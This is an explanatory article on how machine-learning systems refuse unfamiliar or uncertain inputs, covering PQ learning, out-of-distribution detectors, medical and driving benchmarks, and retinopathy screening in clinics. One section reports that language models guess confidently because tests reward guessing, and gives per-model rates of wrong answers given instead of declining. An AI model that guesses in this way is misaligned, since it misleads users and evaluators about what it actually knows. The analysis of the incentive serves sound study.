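$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[\text{answers wrongly}] \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{refuses}] \le \varepsilon$$

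The guarantee limits errors on the new inputs, *Q*, and refusals on the old ones, *P*. No method can promise few refusals on *Q*, because if the new inputs are nothing like the old, the only safe course may be to refuse them all. The limit on *P* rules out a useless program that refuses everything. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that no learner can meet these requirements without both the option to refuse and the unlabelled new inputs.

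Rejectron, the algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, can handle the blood test whose training patients were all healthy. Suppose those ten patients had readings of 5, 12, 20, 28, 35, 43, 50, 74, 85 and 95. Ten new patients, whose condition nobody knows yet, have readings of 8, 24, 32, 47, 55, 58, 61, 66, 70 and 90. The tolerance *ε* is 20 percent.

1. Rejectron picks a rule that fits the training data. "Everyone is healthy" makes no mistakes on them.
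2. It looks for a rival rule that disagrees with the first on as many new readings as possible but on no training readings. A penalty enforces the second condition. Disagreeing on one training reading costs 1.1, while disagreeing on all ten new readings would gain only 1. The best rival is that patients between 51 and 73 are ill, which disagrees on five new readings and so gains 0.5.
3. Because 0.5 exceeds the tolerance of 0.2, Rejectron refuses all readings on which the two rules disagree, those from 51 to 73.
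4. It searches again among the remaining readings. Every other gap between training readings contains at most one new reading, so the best rival gains only 0.1. This is within the tolerance, and Rejectron stops.

The finished program answers "healthy" below 51 and above 73 and refuses in between. The true interval fits the training data, so it was one of the possible rivals. If it had disagreed with more than two of the program's ten possible answers, the search would have continued. In this example, at most one answer can be wrong. Rejectron refuses five of the ten patients, whereas requiring unanimity would have meant refusing all ten.

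The unlabelled readings matter because five of them cluster in a gap that contains none of the old readings. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this with the first COVID-19 scans, which may look normal individually but suspicious as a group. In a small experiment, they trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. A variant of Rejectron mostly refused the capitals.

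Rejectron never refuses a training input, so with enough data it will refuse few later inputs from the same process. How much data is enough depends on the flexibility of the class of rules. Its measure *d*, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, which is two for intervals. With *n* labelled and *n* unlabelled examples, refusals on the old process are at most *ε*\* and errors on the new one at most 2*ε*\*, where

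$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − *δ*. For intervals, *δ* = 0.05 and 10,000 examples of each kind, the limits are 13 percent for refusals and 26 percent for errors. A million examples of each kind bring them down to 1.5 and 3.1 percent. That is a lot of data for a rule with two unknown numbers. For a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, *d* is so large that the formula gives limits above 100 percent at any realistic *n*. Better mathematics could improve the constants, but Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes of rules, no learner can do better than a multiple of √(*d*/*n*).

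### How many new inputs will the system refuse?

A hospital or car maker will want to know how often the program refuses after the change. Goldwasser and colleagues bound this by

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[\text{refuses}] \;\le\; \Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{refuses}] + \|P-Q\|_{TV}$$

The last term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two processes give to any set of inputs. It runs from 0, when the processes are identical, to 1, when no input could come from both. If 30 percent of a hospital's images now come from a scanner whose images the old process never produced, and the rest are as before, the distance is 0.3. A program that refused 1 percent of the old images will refuse at most 31 percent of the hospital's current images.

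To prove this limit, one can draw an input from *Q* by drawing one from *P* and then sometimes replacing it, where the probability of replacement equals the distance between *P* and *Q*. The program refuses the final input only if it would have refused the original or if the input was replaced. The probability that it refuses an input from *Q* is therefore at most the probability that it refuses one from *P* plus the distance.

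The bound is often too pessimistic, because the program may be able to answer many of the replaced inputs. A second bound covers kinds of input that merely become more common. If some images are at most twice as likely under the new process as under the old, refusals of those images make up at most 2 percent of all the new images.

The error guarantee counts wrong answers as a share of all new inputs, including refused ones. If the program refuses 31 percent of the new images and answers 1 percent of them wrongly, its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is about 1.4 percent. If it refuses 99 percent and gets the remaining 1 percent wrong, it still meets the same guarantee, although every answer it gives is wrong. A low error rate is therefore reassuring only if coverage is also reasonable.

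### Which assumptions hold in a clinic or a car?

PQ learning assumes no concept shift, meaning that the right label for a given input stays the same. In a clinic, this assumption can hold even for a new disease if the reader only has to distinguish "clear" from "disease". A new grading rule breaks it, and a new scanner may too. In driving, the assumption holds for pedestrians but not for the British "50" sign.

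The true rule must also belong to a known class of limited flexibility. Nobody can check this for chest X-rays or street scenes, and small departures from it weaken the guarantee a lot. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the achievable limit on errors and refusals grows with the square root of the error rate of the best rule in the class. If that rule is wrong on up to 1 percent of both the old and the new inputs, the limit is 10 percent, up to a constant factor.

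Medical diagnosis and autonomous driving differ most in whether unlabelled new inputs are available in advance. A hospital with a new scanner can collect several thousand images and run the algorithm on them before using the model for diagnosis. Even a late refusal can be useful, since a group of odd lung scans found after some weeks may alert doctors to a new disease, though too late to protect the first few patients who have it.

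A car that encounters an overturned lorry has to react at once, and it has no collection of similar scenes to compare it with. Its maker can gather video from a new city before sending cars there, which could reveal unfamiliar road layouts and local vehicles. But the guarantee concerns average errors over the new process, so it would hardly cover an event that happens there once a year. For such events, a car needs a detector that judges each scene as it arrives, and that detector would not come with this guarantee.

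Refusals may also mostly affect certain groups of people. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against PQ learning where the training data under-represent a group, as with face classifiers trained mainly on light-skinned people. They prefer collecting more varied data, or sometimes not using machine learning at all. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* adds that an operator can deliberately lower a model's confidence for chosen groups to deny them service while appearing cautious. A hospital that buys a system with a refusal option should therefore ask whom it refuses as well as how often.

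### Faster algorithms and sequences of actions

Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in the class, and for many simple classes nobody knows a fast one. Later work has mostly tried to remove this obstacle. Kalai and Kanade showed that PQ learning is exactly as hard computationally as reliable learning, by which they mean learning from noisy labels while almost entirely avoiding one type of error, such as false alarms. This differs from the reliable learning that Rivest and Sloan proposed. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm separates the inputs by the classifier's answer. Within each group, it trains further classifiers to tell new inputs from old ones and refuses those that are clearly new.

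For a hospital, deciding whether to accept a new scanner's images as a whole is, in general, no easier than deciding about each image. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. Without assumptions about the training process, any efficient method that accepts or rejects an entire set of new inputs can be turned into one that decides input by input. Both tasks are hard even for rules that divide the inputs with a single flat boundary. An efficient method for such rules would also solve a long-standing problem about learning "or" combinations of "and" conditions, which was still open when the paper appeared in May 2026.

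Better results exist when the training inputs follow a simple known pattern. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first PQ algorithms that, in theory, stay fast enough to use as the number of input features grows, for example when the features follow a bell curve. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) made such algorithms much faster for several classes of rules. Chest X-rays follow no such pattern, so these results do not yet give a hospital a guarantee.

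Driving adds the difficulty that each action affects what the car meets next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions. The learner is given an expert's recorded situations and actions from one environment, but only the situations from a second environment. Dashcam video from a new city, for example, shows the road but not the steering.

The SeqRejectron algorithm chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that matches the expert's recorded actions, along with a small set of rival policies that also match them. It follows the first policy until a rival prescribes a different action, then stops. The guarantee limits how often it stops in the old environment and how much worse than the expert it does in the new one before stopping. Ideally, a car that has learned on dry roads would pull over in a blizzard before attempting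 a normal turn on ice.

Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version in five simulated tasks, none of them driving. In one, a pendulum became 40 percent heavier, and in another, a walking robot lost 60 percent of its motor torque. Handing over to the expert recovered 51 to 99.8 percent of the performance gap between the original policy and the expert. In the unchanged environments, the program handed over in 1.6 to 6.2 percent of episodes. But in four of the five tasks, simpler ways of comparing policies did about as well. The method also recovered none of the gap when the robot was shoved once at the start, because the situations that followed looked like those in training.

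Of these guarantees, this one is the closest to the self-driving problem, but it still needs recordings of an expert in the new environment. It does not limit how often the car stops, so after a large change the car might stop on nearly every trip. The theory also assumes that an expert can take over from the program at any moment and without penalty, which is not true of a sleeping passenger.

### Tests that reward guessing

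Developers have little reason to build in refusal if the tests they compete on penalise it. Adam Kalai, who helped define PQ learning, argued with colleagues in 2025 that this happens with language models, because common tests give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns none. A program with a chance *p* of being right then scores *p* points on average by answering and none by refusing, so it should always guess, however small *p* is. A developer who selects or trains programs by their scores will end up with programs that guess.

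Suppose two X-ray readers both know the answer for 80 of 100 images. One guesses on the remaining 20, gets half of them right, and scores 90. The other refuses all 20 and scores 80. The guesser scores higher, although it gave ten patients a wrong answer and the other reader gave none.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, the expected score from answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). This is above zero, the score for a refusal, only when

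$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With *k* = 9, a program should answer only if it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. This is Chow's rule again, with a refusal counted as a tenth as bad as a mistake. The guesser now gains 90 points and loses 90, so it scores zero, while the cautious reader still scores 80.

The penalties in a test have to match how bad each outcome is in actual use. The hospital in the first example needs different penalties for different mistakes, because it considers a missed disease 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If the penalty is 50 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.3 for a referral, the best strategy is again to refer patients whose probability of disease is between 0.6 and 70 percent. But a test can reward refusal only on the kinds of input it contains. A test of ordinary chest X-rays will reward a model for referring faint shadows, but will give its developers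 no reason to make it refuse a knee X-ray.

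## Whether a system can recognise an unfamiliar input

To refuse a knee X-ray as unfamiliar, a program needs a number that differs between familiar and unfamiliar images. The ideal number is the ratio in the combined refusal rule, which compares how likely the unfamiliar and familiar processes are to produce the image. Nobody can calculate this ratio, so engineers use programs called detectors to compute substitutes for it. Most detectors reuse a classifier already trained for its ordinary task.

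### How detectors score an image

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability, the classifier's confidence in its top answer, and refuses an image when that score is low. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises all the methods it covers, but reports that this one is still competitive with far more elaborate ones on standard tests. It cannot help with the knee in the earlier example, which got the same 95 percent as a chest. A variant uses the highest raw score, which does separate the two images because it was 5 for the chest and −4 for the knee. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that the two scores often perform alike on small image collections, but that the raw score can do much better when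 there are many classes.

Other detectors look one step further back. Just before its final calculation, a network reduces the image to a list of numbers called features, often several hundred of them. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features *h*(*x*) lie from the nearest class of training images:

$$d(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here *μ*<sub>*c*</sub> is the average of the features for class *c*, and the matrix Σ records how widely the features vary and which of them vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5. An image that differs from the class average by 5 units in only the first feature gets a distance of 25, while one that differs by 5 units in only the second gets a distance of 1, because training images often differ from the average by that much in the second feature.

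An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

If ten networks all give an X-ray a 50 percent chance of disease, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it ambiguity. If five give another X-ray a 99 percent chance and five give it 1 percent, the average is still 50 percent and the total is still 1 bit, but about 0.92 bits of it is disagreement. In theory, the hospital should make an ambiguity refusal for the first X-ray and a novelty refusal for the second.

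A generative model needs no labels. It uses the training images to estimate the density *p*(*x*), which is roughly how likely the familiar process is to produce an image like *x*. The detector refuses images with a low density. This seems the most direct approach, since *p*(*x*) is one of the two terms in the ideal ratio.

### How good is a good detector?

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs a detector flags against the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. As with Zech and colleagues' pneumonia scores, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

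A hospital has to pick one threshold, so researchers also report the false-positive rate at 95 percent detection, or FPR95. The term has two definitions. In papers on road scenes, it is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. In many papers on image classifiers, it is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. Lower is better in both cases.

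Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but a detector's usefulness does. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar images and refuses 5 percent of familiar ones, in a hospital where 1 percent of images are unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 images, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones but also refuses 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 590 refusals, about 16 percent, are therefore of unfamiliar images, though a few of the others may happen to prevent an error.

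| Unfamiliar images in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Familiar images refused | Share of refusals justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 950 | 50 | 450 | 68% |
| **100** | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| **10** | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 500 | 2% |

Few of the detectors in the studies below reach 95 and 5 percent on difficult inputs.

### Unsure, unusual or from elsewhere

Li and colleagues think that the usual detectors measure the wrong thing. A confidence score measures how uncertain the classification is, and a feature distance measures how unusual the image is in the features the network learned for separating its own classes. Neither measures whether the image came from a different process from the training images, so a detector based on either can give the wrong answer.

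To demonstrate this, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

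A network's confidence scores can be low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network trained on ImageNet often has low confidence in any one label. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to distinguish these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belonged to no ImageNet class, got about the same confidence scores as familiar images. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95 percent of the familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

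Li and colleagues tested whether the features lack the necessary information or the detectors just use it badly. They trained an "oracle", a simple classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, labelled as such. No real detector gets such help. Even so, the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from the most difficult set of new classes. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle could draw only flat boundaries and a curved one might do better, but the result is a serious warning that the features may lack the necessary information.

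Li and colleagues also found that when they restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the most informative directions among the features, its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for detecting one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse at detecting others, so an engineer would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar images the system would receive. PQ learning gets some of that information from a batch of new inputs, but these detectors score each image separately.

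The obvious remedies have problems of their own. More data makes the members of an ensemble agree more, and with unlimited familiar data their disagreement would vanish, although unfamiliar images would still exist. In an experiment with a mathematical approximation to an ensemble, detection got worse as the training set grew. Li and colleagues also added a third class, "other", to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the new class. The classifier then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice.

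Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of images from outside its classes. This improved the detection of new classes in most of the tests but reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. A hospital that needs its classifier to work with a slightly different scanner could therefore lose more than it gains from this training.

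Generative models fail for a less obvious reason, which is that a more accurate model of familiar inputs can be worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from an equally wide curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same probability density, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, scores larger numbers as more unfamiliar and reaches 0.92, the best possible result. This can happen because *p*(*x*) is only one of the two densities in the ratio. Li and colleagues saw the same effect with real image features. The more they degraded a model of the features, the better it detected new classes.

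### The case for simple detectors

In medicine, people sometimes know what the unfamiliar inputs will be, and much of this criticism depends on their not knowing. Clinics photograph the back of the eye with dedicated cameras under standard conditions, so a program that reads these photographs mainly needs protection from a limited range of misfiled images. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, used 61,143 images to build and test detectors for this task. One detector was a collection of 100 decision trees, a method that predates deep learning. It used 39 measurements, such as how round the image is and whether its corners are dark. The trees and a neural network both reached an AUROC of 1.000. At the lowest resolution, the trees took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, while the network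 took 183.

VUNO trained both detectors on eye photographs and on other images, including brain scans, chest X-rays and pictures of teeth, which amounts to adding an "other" class. Its listed training sources also include the two collections, of skin photographs and bowel endoscopy, that supplied the non-eye images for the external test. The study therefore provides little evidence about kinds of image absent from training, and none about a new eye disease in an otherwise normal photograph. Still, it suggests that a hospital could solve the knee problem cheaply by training a small program to recognise chest images.

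For less predictable inputs, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier partly address the difficulty of choosing a detector. They measured eight properties of a network's features on its training data, such as how tightly each class clusters around its average, and used them to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors without needing any unfamiliar images for that network. They trained the method on one network design and applied it to another, where it cut the shortfall from the best available detector by 55 to 80 percent compared with always using the strongest single one. But they judged each shortlist by its best member, which an engineer would still have to identify, and a shortlist doesn't help if all the detectors are poor.

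Flawed tests account for part of the problem. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark that had included one of the classifier's training classes among the "unfamiliar" images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still supports Li and colleagues' view of the underlying problem, because its own experiments also show a gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle.

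A more accurate classifier is not a dependable solution either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same design but different training. A network's accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well a detector would work with it.

### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison for medicine, tested 24 detectors on tissue slides, videos of gallbladder surgery and brain MRI. The table shows its results on "near-OOD" images, which resemble the familiar ones but differ enough to make the classifier unreliable. Examples are cells from another type of cancer, unfamiliar surgical instruments and brains with strokes. Dropout, in the last row, is similar to an ensemble but takes less computation, because it runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

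| Detector | AUROC, tissue | AUROC, surgery | AUROC, brain | Average AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mahalanobis, many layers** | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 12% |
| **ViM (features and raw scores)** | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 49% |
| **Mahalanobis, one layer** | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 51% |
| **Maximum softmax probability** | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 92% |
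| **Dropout** | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 92% |

The last column applies when the threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar images. In the hospital with 100 unfamiliar images in 10,000, the runner-up, ViM, would catch about 51 of them and the maximum softmax probability about 8. Refusing 5 percent of images at random would catch 5 of them.

The winning method combines Mahalanobis distances from every layer of the network, and its near-perfect average is misleading. It almost perfectly distinguished familiar cells from those of another species, photographed with a different scanner at a different institution, but did much worse on another cell type from the same species, scanner and institution. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that it mostly detects changes in the look of the image, which appear in a network's early layers as differences in edges and colours. An X-ray of an early COVID-19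 patient, taken on the usual machine, would be the harder kind of case.

The winning detector also learned how to weight the layers from examples of unfamiliar images, an advantage that a hospital would not have. Gutbrod and colleagues also tuned the other detectors' settings on such examples. All the numbers in the table may therefore overstate how well the detectors would work on a disease that nobody has seen.

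Confidence scores were sometimes higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. When the surgical classifier labelled an image "grasper", its average confidence was 79 percent for familiar images and 94 percent for images of robotic surgery on pigs, which showed instruments absent from its training data. Confidence scores were also worse at detecting images from entirely different procedures, such as eye surgery (AUROC 0.33), than near-OOD images, so even grossly unfamiliar images are not easy to catch without a suitable detector.

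In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on CT scans that differed from the training scans only in how the machine had taken them. They used scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer and trained models to predict how long patients would live or remain free of various kinds of relapse. For each of four scanner settings, such as slice thickness and exposure time, they trained on scans with the more common values and tested on the others. They trained a separate model for each pairing of a setting with one of four outcomes, making 16 models.

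Changing the setting often had a large effect on the models' scores, which measured the chance of correctly ranking which of two patients would have the event first. The score for predicting the spread of cancer to distant parts of the body fell from 0.89 to 0.59 when the exposure time changed. A change in slice thickness made almost no difference to the score for predicting overall survival.

Detectors designed for classifiers could barely distinguish the changed scans from familiar ones. Their AUROCs, averaged over the four settings, ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 depending on the detector and the outcome. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate familiar scans as more unusual than unfamiliar ones. Zhao and colleagues explain that a raw score in a survival model describes risk over time, not confidence in a class, so detectors that rely on the size of that score can rank scans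 in the wrong order.

Their own detector, HazardDev, compares a patient's predicted risk in each of eight time intervals with the average for the training patients. It did best, but its averages were only 0.56 to 0.59. It also keeps the signs of the differences when adding them up, so a very ill patient on the usual scanner would look unfamiliar too.

How easily HazardDev could detect a change was only weakly correlated with how much harm the change did (0.26 across the 16 models, or 0.05 when calculated from ranks). Scanner settings can be checked more directly. CT machines record them in the image file, so a hospital can compare the recorded slice thickness with the values used in training instead of using a detector to estimate it from the pixels.

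Even a good detector of unfamiliar images may be a poor guide to when a program should refuse. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied a program that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. The detectors that best recognised images from other hospitals were based on a separate network that had learned to identify the scanner. But the program was more accurate when its own uncertainty, rather than these detectors, was used to choose which images it should answer. An image from a new scanner is unfamiliar, but the program may still read it correctly. Guérin and colleagues likewise found that their ranking of monitors changed when they counted errors instead of unfamiliar images.

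### Road scenes

A car's detector must locate unfamiliar objects within a scene, so researchers grade it on every pixel or lidar point. One current benchmark, STU, combines lidar with eight cameras that cover the car's entire surroundings. According to *ReinSeg* (2026), the benchmark's evaluation uses 1,960 scans with 193,879,969 lidar points, of which 87,499, or about one in 2,200, belong to anomalous objects.

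When anomalies are this rare, a detector can have a high AUROC even though most of its flags are wrong. A detector that caught 95 percent of the anomalous points and wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the others would raise about 1.9 million false alarms against 83,000 correct ones, so only 4 percent of its flags would be right. *ReinSeg* therefore uses average precision as its main measure. Precision is the share of flagged points that are anomalous, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds.

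Fishyscapes, an older benchmark that uses camera images, shows how far methods have come. *OoDDINO* (2025) gives these results for its Lost & Found images, which show small obstacles on the road:

| Detector | AUROC | Average precision | Ordinary pixels flagged when catching 95% of anomalous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum softmax probability** | 0.908 | 0.403 | 10.36% |
| **Mahalanobis** | 0.968 | 0.566 | 11.24% |
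| **RPL (2023)** | 0.994 | 0.706 | 2.52% |
| ***OoDDINO*** | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.06% |

In a scene with a million ordinary pixels, the maximum softmax probability would wrongly flag about 104,000 and the newest method about 600, a much larger improvement than one would guess from AUROC. A car's software can also ignore scattered false alarms and respond only to clusters of flagged pixels.

The newest method catches 95 percent of anomalous pixels with hardly any false alarms, but its AUROC is not quite perfect, so nearly all of the remaining error must come from the other 5 percent. On average, the method rates between 10 and 12 percent of ordinary pixels as more anomalous than one of these missed pixels. The missed pixels hardly matter if they are the edges of objects the method has otherwise found, but if they make up whole objects, the car will miss those objects at any practical threshold.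 The published averages do not show which is the case.

Benchmarks of this kind are also limited in scope and size. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that the standard ones ignore pixels outside the road and pavement, so a detector can flag the sky or a building without lowering its score. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) describes one benchmark with only 60 images and another with 110, 100 of them for testing. By the rule of three, a detector that found the object in all 100 could still miss 3 percent of such objects. *SAFe* (2026) uses a larger benchmark, ISSU, which also tests detectors on scenes from a different source than their training data, which is closer to what happens when a car enters a new city.

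### Language models and stated confidence

It is often unclear what would count as unfamiliar to a large language model, because developers train it on such a broad range of text. *AP-OOD* (2026) distinguishes inputs from outside the training distribution from questions that a model is unlikely to answer truthfully. A model may answer an unusual question correctly and get a common one wrong. Most tests of refusal in language models check whether the answers are true, so they are more relevant to errors than to unfamiliar inputs.

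One easy way to decide when a chatbot should refuse is to have it state its confidence along with its answer. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, tested this in November with eight vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. The models had to classify single slices of brain MRI by whether they showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Of the 3,888 slices, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the rest from healthy volunteers.

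For each model, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tried every possible confidence threshold on the glioma patients' slices. No threshold kept the error rate among the answered slices to 5 percent or less. When the limit was raised to 10 percent, the best model, Gemma-4-12B, could answer 24.4 percent of the slices, and no other model could answer more than 2.5 percent. These results overstate the models' performance, because the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing which answers were right.

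Stated confidence depended mostly on which answer a model gave. Gemma-4-12B's confidence averaged 97 percent when it reported a tumour and about 90 percent when it reported none, whether or not the answer was right. If the hospital tolerated a 20 percent error rate, accepting every "tumour" answer would cover 52 percent of the slices, compared with 48 percent for the best confidence threshold.

Such a rule depends heavily on the mix of patients. About 70 percent of the glioma patients' slices showed an abnormality, and 17 percent of Gemma-4-12B's "tumour" answers were wrong. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 81 percent would be wrong if only 10 percent of slices were abnormal. Testing on healthy people can be equally misleading. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5 percent target on the volunteers without refusing anything, because it rarely reported a tumour, but it found only 42 percent of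 the patients' abnormal slices.

Some of the apparent errors may be due to the labels, which came from outlines that experts had drawn using several types of scan. An abnormality might not be visible on the one slice that the model received. However, when Sabbaghziarani and colleagues kept only large abnormalities and slices far from any outline, the four models they rechecked still had no usable threshold at 5 percent. The models had downloadable weights and were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, so stronger ones might do better. The study also cites work in which a model's internal probabilities were a better guide than its stated confidence.

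Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested refusal on text-only medical exam questions. They used a language model to remove information needed to answer the multiple-choice questions, then added an option to abstain. Human reviewers agreed that abstaining was right for 78 percent of the altered questions they checked. When a model abstained, the reviewers agreed 71 percent of the time, but it abstained on only 13 percent of the questions where they thought it should. These percentages are probably rough, because they would fit a sample of just 49 questions with 7 abstentions.

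Machcha and colleagues found that offering models an explicit option to abstain raised their uncertainty far more than removing essential information did. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and letting some models reason at length before answering made them abstain slightly less. Removing information from medical exam questions tests how models handle ambiguity rather than unfamiliarity, since such questions are otherwise very familiar to language models.

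The newest models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and calculates how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it does not answer correctly. In November 2026, this share was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model answered more questions correctly (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

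A strong model can therefore avoid frequent guessing. But the figure does not count false refusals or correct answers, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0 percent. Out of 100 questions, a model that can answer 70 correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the rest gives about 18 wrong answers. One that can answer 40 correctly and guesses on 11 percent of the rest gives about 7 wrong answers, but it leaves 53 questions unanswered.

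## Refusal in medical diagnosis

When a diagnostic model leaves a case unanswered in a clinic, someone else has to examine the patient, and the effect on the patient depends on who does that and how soon. Some medical products reject images as too poor to read. Others report only their highest-confidence results and leave the remaining cases to a doctor.

### Ungradable images

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't found in time. IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for this damage without a doctor looking at them. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018. The program refers the patient to an eye specialist, recommends another test in a year, or reports that the photographs are not good enough to grade.

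*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports a test of a diagnostic program at ten primary care sites in the United States. Experts established the correct diagnosis for 852 patients. The program gave a result for 819 of them, with a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent. It gave no result for the other 33 (3.9 percent) because their photographs were unusable.

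The share of unusable photographs was low partly because staff could retake them. When the software rejected a photograph, staff took another, and if that also failed, they used eye drops to widen the patient's pupils. About a quarter of the patients needed the drops. A retake takes a few minutes, so refusing is worthwhile even when the risk of a wrong answer is small.

This kind of quality check is a narrow form of novelty refusal, because the developers knew in advance what bad photographs look like, as VUNO's researchers did with misfiled images. A sharp photograph of an eye with some other disease will pass the check, and the program will then report only on diabetic damage.

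### When the fallback is a trip to hospital

Google's retinopathy program ran into more problems in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used it. The nurses had previously sent photographs to an eye specialist and could wait weeks for the results. The program returned results in minutes if it accepted the photograph, but in the first six months it rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images. If the nurses submitted one image per eye, between 21 and 42 percent of patients had at least one rejected.

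The developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong answers, but many of the clinics had no room that staff could darken. In a bright room the pupils shrink, less of the camera's flash reaches the retina, and the photograph comes out dark. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was difficult for anyone who had no car or could not easily leave work. Nurses were frustrated because they could read some of the blurry photographs that the program had rejected.

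Rejecting most of those images may have been right, given the program's limits. The mistake was not planning what would happen to patients after a rejection. Relying on a nurse's judgement, or having a specialist review the rejected photograph remotely, would have been a much cheaper fallback than a hospital visit.

In a later Thai study of 7,651 patients, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) had retina specialists review the program's results. The program found 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, and the specialists found 84.8 percent. However, 31.5 percent of the patients still needed referral to a specialist, for reasons including suspected disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images.

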